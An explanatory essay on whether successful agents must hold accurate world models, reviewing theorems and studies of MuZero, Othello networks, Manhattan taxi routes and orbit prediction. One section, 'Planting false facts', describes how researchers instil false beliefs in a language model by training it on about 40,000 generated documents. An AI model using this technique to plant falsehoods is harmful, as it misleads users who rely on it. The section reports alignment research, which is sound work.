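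An agent that can't see everything may also need to remember things. Suppose the road beyond a certain junction is clear on 90 per cent of ordinary days and 10 per cent of market days, but the junction itself always looks the same. A driver who has forgotten what day it is and always bets on a clear road wins 90 per cent of the time on ordinary days and 10 per cent on market days. The best possible driver wins 90 per cent of the time on both. The forgetful driver's failure rate, measured as a shortfall relative to the best driver, is 0 on ordinary days and 0.89 on market days. If the two are equally common, the average is 0.44, the same as tossing a coin. Nayebi proves a general version: if two histories call for opposite and confident bets, an agent can do well at both only if its memory distinguishes them.

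### How much a single goal requires

Many agents have only one goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much we can learn about the world from a policy if we know it is the best one for a single goal.

Suppose a town has three junctions, and the driver can turn left or right at each. That makes 2³ = 8 possible policies. If we know nothing about the town, each is equally likely to be the best for getting to the chemist. Learning which one is best rules out seven eighths of the possible towns, which gives us 3 bits of information, one for each junction.

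In a world with n states and m actions (n now stands for the number of states, not the depth of a goal), there are mⁿ policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is the best one in an equal share of possible worlds, so learning which one is best gives us

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m

bits of information. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits. A full description of such a world has to specify 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 probabilities. Even a single bit about each of them would come to almost 200 times as much as the policy contains.

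The result applies to almost any goal that consists of collecting reward from states, whether the agent is maximizing its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average, or a total in which later rewards count for less. But the policy must be exactly optimal and can't use randomness or memory. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy contains.

These 200 bits specify the best action in each state. An agent's means-end beliefs, if it had any, would contain the same information. The bits include very little about why those actions work or how likely they are to, so an agent with one goal can be as successful as possible while containing only a tiny part of the truth about its world.

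### Does the agent believe what its policy contains?

Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses its world model to plan, or that it knows what the model contains.

Someone could give the bridge driver a booklet with an entry for every value of k, such as "k = 6, flash the headlights". The driver would then make the right bet every time, and we could work out from those bets that P is about 0.7. But the driver might not know that the booklet has anything to do with how often people get across the bridge. The theorem applies to this driver just as it applies to one who has counted the crossings.

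On a dispositional account of belief, but not on a representational one, the driver with the booklet comes close to believing that P is about 0.7.

In practice, a belief about P differs from the booklet because it can be combined with any goal that involves the bridge, whereas each booklet entry is tied to one goal. If the council repairs the bridge and P rises to 0.9, a driver who believes this can at once work out new choices for every such goal. The driver with the booklet has to replace the entries for k = 7 and k = 8, and any others that depended on the old value of P. The theorem can't distinguish these drivers because it assumes a world that doesn't change.

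The number of possible goals gives some reason to think that very general agents have more than a booklet. As Cifuentes points out, this number grows doubly exponentially with the goals' depth, so no real agent could store a separate answer for each one. It would have to work out the answers from something more compact, and a set of probabilities is an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but the proofs don't use it. They use a much smaller family of goals, for which a booklet might be enough.

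The method can also recover a false model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that does well by the standards of its own model, which may be wrong. The same series of bets reveals that model, within the same margin of error. If the driver consistently acts as if P were 0.4, we get 0.4. Consistent choices are therefore enough to reveal a model, but we need the agent's actual success to show that the model is accurate. This improves on Savage's theorem, which has no such test of accuracy.

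### Which goals, and how soon?

Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals in the 2025 theorem "feels unnatural", and that being good at these goals amounts to modelling the individual probabilities. Both objections seem fair. Hardly anyone has the goal of crossing a bridge at most seven times out of ten, and asking the driver to choose between "at most 7" and "more than 7" is close to asking what P is.

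Ordinary goals can involve similar choices, though. A courier may have to choose between promising ten deliveries by the bridge and paying for the ferry, and the right choice depends on P. But as with the umbrella, the courier needs to know only which side of a threshold P is on. Agents with ordinary goals probably need to know fewer probabilities, and less precisely, than the agents in the theorem.

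The theorem also requires the agent to know these things from the start. The driver's first action commits them to a bet before they have tried the bridge. A driver who has just moved to the town would do badly, even if they could learn the odds within a week. By Legg and Hutter's measure, that driver could still be highly intelligent, because a bad first week would make little difference over a long career. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that has finished learning, or one that has to succeed without practice. Richens and colleagues mention the risk of death as a reason an animal might have to succeed at its first attempt.

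### Facts that success doesn't depend on

Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test, such as different conditions on streets outside the delivery driver's round. The same is true of facts about the distant past that make no difference to what happens next.

The theorems also don't require the agent to be right about what things are. The researcher lists the states, and the method recovers the probabilities of moving between them. A belief in Plantinga's witch-trees would not change those probabilities.

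An agent can even be wrong about something that will matter later. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It knows exactly how often patients do well on each. Some patients have good blood pressure and others don't, and this also affects how they do. Now suppose that everyone starts taking a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that the AI might have:

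| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

Before the second drug is introduced, the AI correctly chooses treatment B whichever model it has. Nobody watching could tell which model that is, because the models all fit everything that has happened so far. They make different predictions about how patients who normally have poor blood pressure would respond if it were good, which the AI has never seen. At least one of the models must be wrong, and an AI that has the wrong one may then start giving most of its patients the worse treatment.

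This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which applies to agents that do well under many changes. An AI that kept choosing well after the second drug couldn't have a model that favours the wrong treatment. Bellot and colleagues show that watching an AI in more environments narrows down what it might believe. If we tell the AI that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

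Some beliefs remain hidden however many environments we look at. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes knowing what will happen if you do something from knowing what would have happened if you had done something else. Suppose there are two roads out of a town, and each is open on half of all days, at random. In one version of the town, both roads are open on the same days. In another, exactly one of them is open each day. If a driver tries the left road and finds it shut, the right one would have been open in the second version but not in the first.

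If the driver can try only one road a day and sees only that road, the two towns offer the same chance of success for every goal. So a driver could be perfect at every goal and still be wrong about what would have happened on the other road. Nayebi proves that even an agent that is optimal at all the test goals doesn't, in general, reveal the answers to such questions.

The same gap limits what we can learn from an AI's choices about its view of harm. On one common definition, a treatment harms a patient if they would have done better without it. Before the second drug, 60 per cent of the medical AI's patients do well on treatment B, and 40 per cent would do well on treatment A. The AI would choose B in either of two cases. It might believe that everyone who would do well on A also does well on B, so that B harms nobody, or it might believe that the two groups don't overlap, so that B harms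 40 per cent of its patients.

Bellot and colleagues find that we can infer even less about an AI's fairness from its behaviour, if a fair decision is one that would have worked out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. Suppose 60 per cent of one group do well. The AI might believe that if those same people had belonged to another group, none of them would have done well, or that all of them would have. Either belief is compatible with everything the AI has done.

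## What trained AI systems turn out to hold: 2020 to 2026

An AI's choices leave open much of what it might believe, but researchers can also look inside it. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the network does well at some task. Nobody has to put a map or a rulebook into the network, so researchers can train one to do a task well and then find out whether it acquired an accurate model during training.

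### A model that only has to get the value right

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being given the rules. To plan, MuZero converts its input, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move it considers, it calculates a new hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, the move it would choose next, and the value of the new position, meaning the reward it can expect from there on. Training corrects only these three predictions, so the hidden state doesn't have to match the real board or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

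MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although DeepMind had given only AlphaZero the rules. It also beat the previous best learning program at 42 of 57 Atari video games.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model like this can be good enough. A planner calculates the value of an action as

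reward + γ × Σ p(next state) × v(next state),

where p comes from its model, v is how much it values each state, and γ is a discount for having to wait. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same answer for every policy and every v that the planner will use. It then makes no difference which of them it plans with.

Suppose a turning leads to Mill Lane on nine days in ten and to Church Lane on the tenth. The delivery driver can finish the round equally well from either, so both are worth 10. If we ignore the discount and the immediate reward, the turning is worth

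0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.

A model in which the turning always leads to Church Lane also gives 10. A driver who uses it will plan perfectly despite being wrong, nine days in ten, about where the van is going.

This can happen even when the streets aren't equally good. If the turning leads to a street worth 0 on half of all days and to one worth 10 on the rest, a model that always predicts a third street, worth 5, is right about the average value even though it predicts the wrong street every day.

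Suppose the first driver also has to collect something from Mill Lane, so that Mill Lane is worth 10 and Church Lane is worth nothing. The turning is worth 9, but the false model gives 0, and only a model with the right probability gives 9. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the planner has to evaluate more policies and value states in more ways, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. The world-model theorems give a similar result, starting from an agent's choices.

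MuZero's success bears on the second reading of the question, about reliable success at one goal. MuZero needs accurate means-end beliefs, because it has to know which moves lead to more reward, but its other beliefs can be false or missing. Whether it has a world model depends on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model as any learned representation of some aspect of an environment that helps with prediction or decisions, and MuZero has one in that sense. Richens and colleagues require nearly correct probabilities for every next state, which MuZero isn't trained to provide.

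MuZero isn't always right about value either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 copies trained on three simple games. It compares the reward MuZero's model predicted for various plans with the reward those plans would really have brought. The errors grew as the plans departed from what MuZero normally did. Like the farmer who was right about barley and wrong about beans, MuZero avoids much of the harm by mostly keeping to what it predicts well, because its search favours moves it was already likely to make. But this also limits how much it can improve by planning.

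### The board inside the Othello network

MuZero's designers gave it a model to train. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network would develop one if it were trained only to continue a list. They used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, and learned to predict a legal next move without being given a board or the rules.

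After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a new network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it still chose illegal moves in those games only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got roughly 26 per cent wrong when the first network was untrained.

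A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if they hadn't changed. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

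Later work supports the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought, marking each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model and also found evidence that they represent the board.

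The Othello network has one goal, and its reliable success at that goal came with an accurate model. Whether success requires such a model depends on the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

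Even in Othello, a network's accurate representation of the board may not carry over to new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that had learned to predict moves and gave them some further training to draw the board. Some of them often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Their original task had rewarded them for telling positions apart only when they allowed different next moves.

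### Directions through Manhattan

The best-known evidence that a network can succeed without an accurate model comes from a study of taxi routes. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". They trained one network on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections. On trips that were not in its training data, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

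Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that a network's routes implied. The map from a network trained on random walks included streets running in directions that contradicted their labels, and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they added random errors to routes from the real map at the rate the network made them. The map they drew from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

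In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the wandering network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal numbers whether the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also edited these numbers to move the taxi's apparent position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

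According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it loses track of where the taxi is. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes. When the taxi is late in a long trip but still far from its destination, which was rare in training, the code for the wrong intersection can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the taxi's actual location. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct code, the share of trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent.

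Many of these errors do no harm because the network gives similar codes to intersections that allow the same turns. When it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still possible.

This is a convincing answer for the wandering network, which has an accurate map but sometimes a false belief about where it is on the map. It doesn't rescue the networks that learned from efficient routes. In this table, the first column of figures comes from Beckmann and colleagues. The others come from Vafa and colleagues, who sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, as a road closure might, and counted how often it still completed a valid route:

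| What the network learned from | Intersections it encodes clearly | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, with varied street lengths | 17.1% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

On ordinary trips, the three networks are almost equally good at finding a valid route, so reliable success at one kind of trip didn't require a clear map. Detours test the third reading, success under changing conditions, and only the network with the clear map passed.

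The comparison is imperfect because the wandering network learned from about 30 times as many routes as the first, which may have helped. But the second network learned from more than ten times as many routes as the first and did no better. The first network also held some information about the taxi's position, since a probe that Vafa and colleagues trained could identify it in 91 per cent of test cases. That figure gives more weight to busy intersections, while Beckmann and colleagues count each intersection once.

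A clear map wasn't enough for good directions either. The wandering network also has an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a compass. When they removed this signal, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

### Orbits without forces

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had discovered Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in those positions.

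Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison program that was given the masses and the planets' relative positions and velocities directly.

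Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started out with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, with a little noise during training. They then varied how many past positions a network could see, and measured how well they could recover two kinds of information from it (1 is perfect):

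| Past positions the network can see | Size and shape of the orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It seems to calculate a force when it has only two positions. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't edit the networks to see what information they used, so this evidence is weaker than that from Othello and the taxis.

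The network with the long history made better predictions because its method copes better with noise, even though it didn't have the clearest information about what makes planets move. The ellipses it fits are the correct orbits for the simulated planets. It leaves out the cause of the motion, but that omission makes no difference under the definition of approximate truth based only on measurements.

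This mainly concerns reliable success at one goal. Predicting where a spacecraft would go after firing its engine would require knowing about forces, because the spacecraft would no longer follow its old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

### Planting false facts

The fourth reading is about whether very high capability guarantees accurate beliefs about everything. One way to test this is to give a capable system a false belief and see whether it becomes less capable.

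Researchers can do this with language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The most effective method was to have another model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true, and train the original model on them along with ordinary web pages.

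The model used the false temperature when writing code for an oven and when estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. It also kept most of the planted facts in a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. When Slocum and colleagues only stated a false fact in the instructions, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under pressure.

Some false claims were too implausible for training to instill firmly. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the cube to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the mistakes in a text that made the same claim, it could identify the claim as false.

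Researchers who used this method to replace a model's knowledge of hazardous topics with falsehoods reported that its other capabilities didn't change. This is good evidence that a capable system can firmly hold some false beliefs, but weak evidence about how many it could hold, because a few falsehoods are a tiny part of what a language model learns. The false beliefs also cause errors in tasks that depend on them, such as the model's oven code, which would probably burn a cake.

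Planting many more false facts would be a harder test, but the results would be difficult to interpret. Researchers have found that teaching a model many new facts can lower its scores on general tests even when the facts aren't false. To show that falsehood lowers the scores, they would have to compare a model that learned many false facts with one that learned equally many true ones in the same way.

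How far a false fact spreads to other beliefs also matters. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compared two small models. In the smaller one, the planted fact changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger one kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always adjust the related ones. The smaller model therefore behaves more as if its beliefs were connected to one another than the larger one does.

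Capable models can also be wrong about a subject when no one has planted a falsehood in them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether leading models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

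With 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The answers counted as correct are experts' opinions, which may sometimes be wrong. Still, these models do difficult mathematics and programming, and that skill evidently didn't bring equally good judgment about research. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models lack relevant knowledge, fail to use what they have, or judge proposals by different standards.

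### Does a language model believe anything?

The discussion so far has treated planted facts as beliefs, but some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. Li and colleagues describe the sceptics' view that a model might perform well by memorising "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words, without representing what the words are about. If so, its success would be like that of the bridge driver with the booklet.

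The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a language model trained to predict text could still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. But they also showed that such beliefs are hard to find. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did badly when the statements contained "not", which suggests the probes had picked up something other than truth.

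In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model is like a belief:

- It should be accurate, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- It should be coherent. If the model gives "the bridge is open" a credence of 0.8, it should give "the bridge is not open" about 0.2.
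- It should be uniform, so that the model represents truth in the same way whether the subject is bridges or biology.
- The model should use it when deciding what to write.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and none is enough by itself. The Othello network's representation of the board is accurate, and the editing experiments show that the network uses it. But it covers only one subject, so it provides little evidence about uniformity.

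Language models are harder to assess. The false baking temperature does well on use because it affects the model's code and estimates. Slocum and colleagues also found that the more plausible planted facts looked much like genuine knowledge inside the model, which is some evidence of uniformity. The model that relied on the false law of gravity also called it false, so it does badly on coherence, and there may be no right answer about which law it believed.

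Older models had trouble with coherence even without planted facts. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people were sitting. It solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave conflicting answers about what could come next, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, a state must be mostly accurate to count as a belief. They have a good reason to include it, because researchers need a way to recognise beliefs. But the criterion makes most of a model's beliefs true by definition, as on Davidson's theory, which is a problem for anyone asking whether capable AI systems have true beliefs. To learn whether success requires truth, we would have to identify a model's beliefs by their coherence, uniformity and use, and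 only then check them against the facts.
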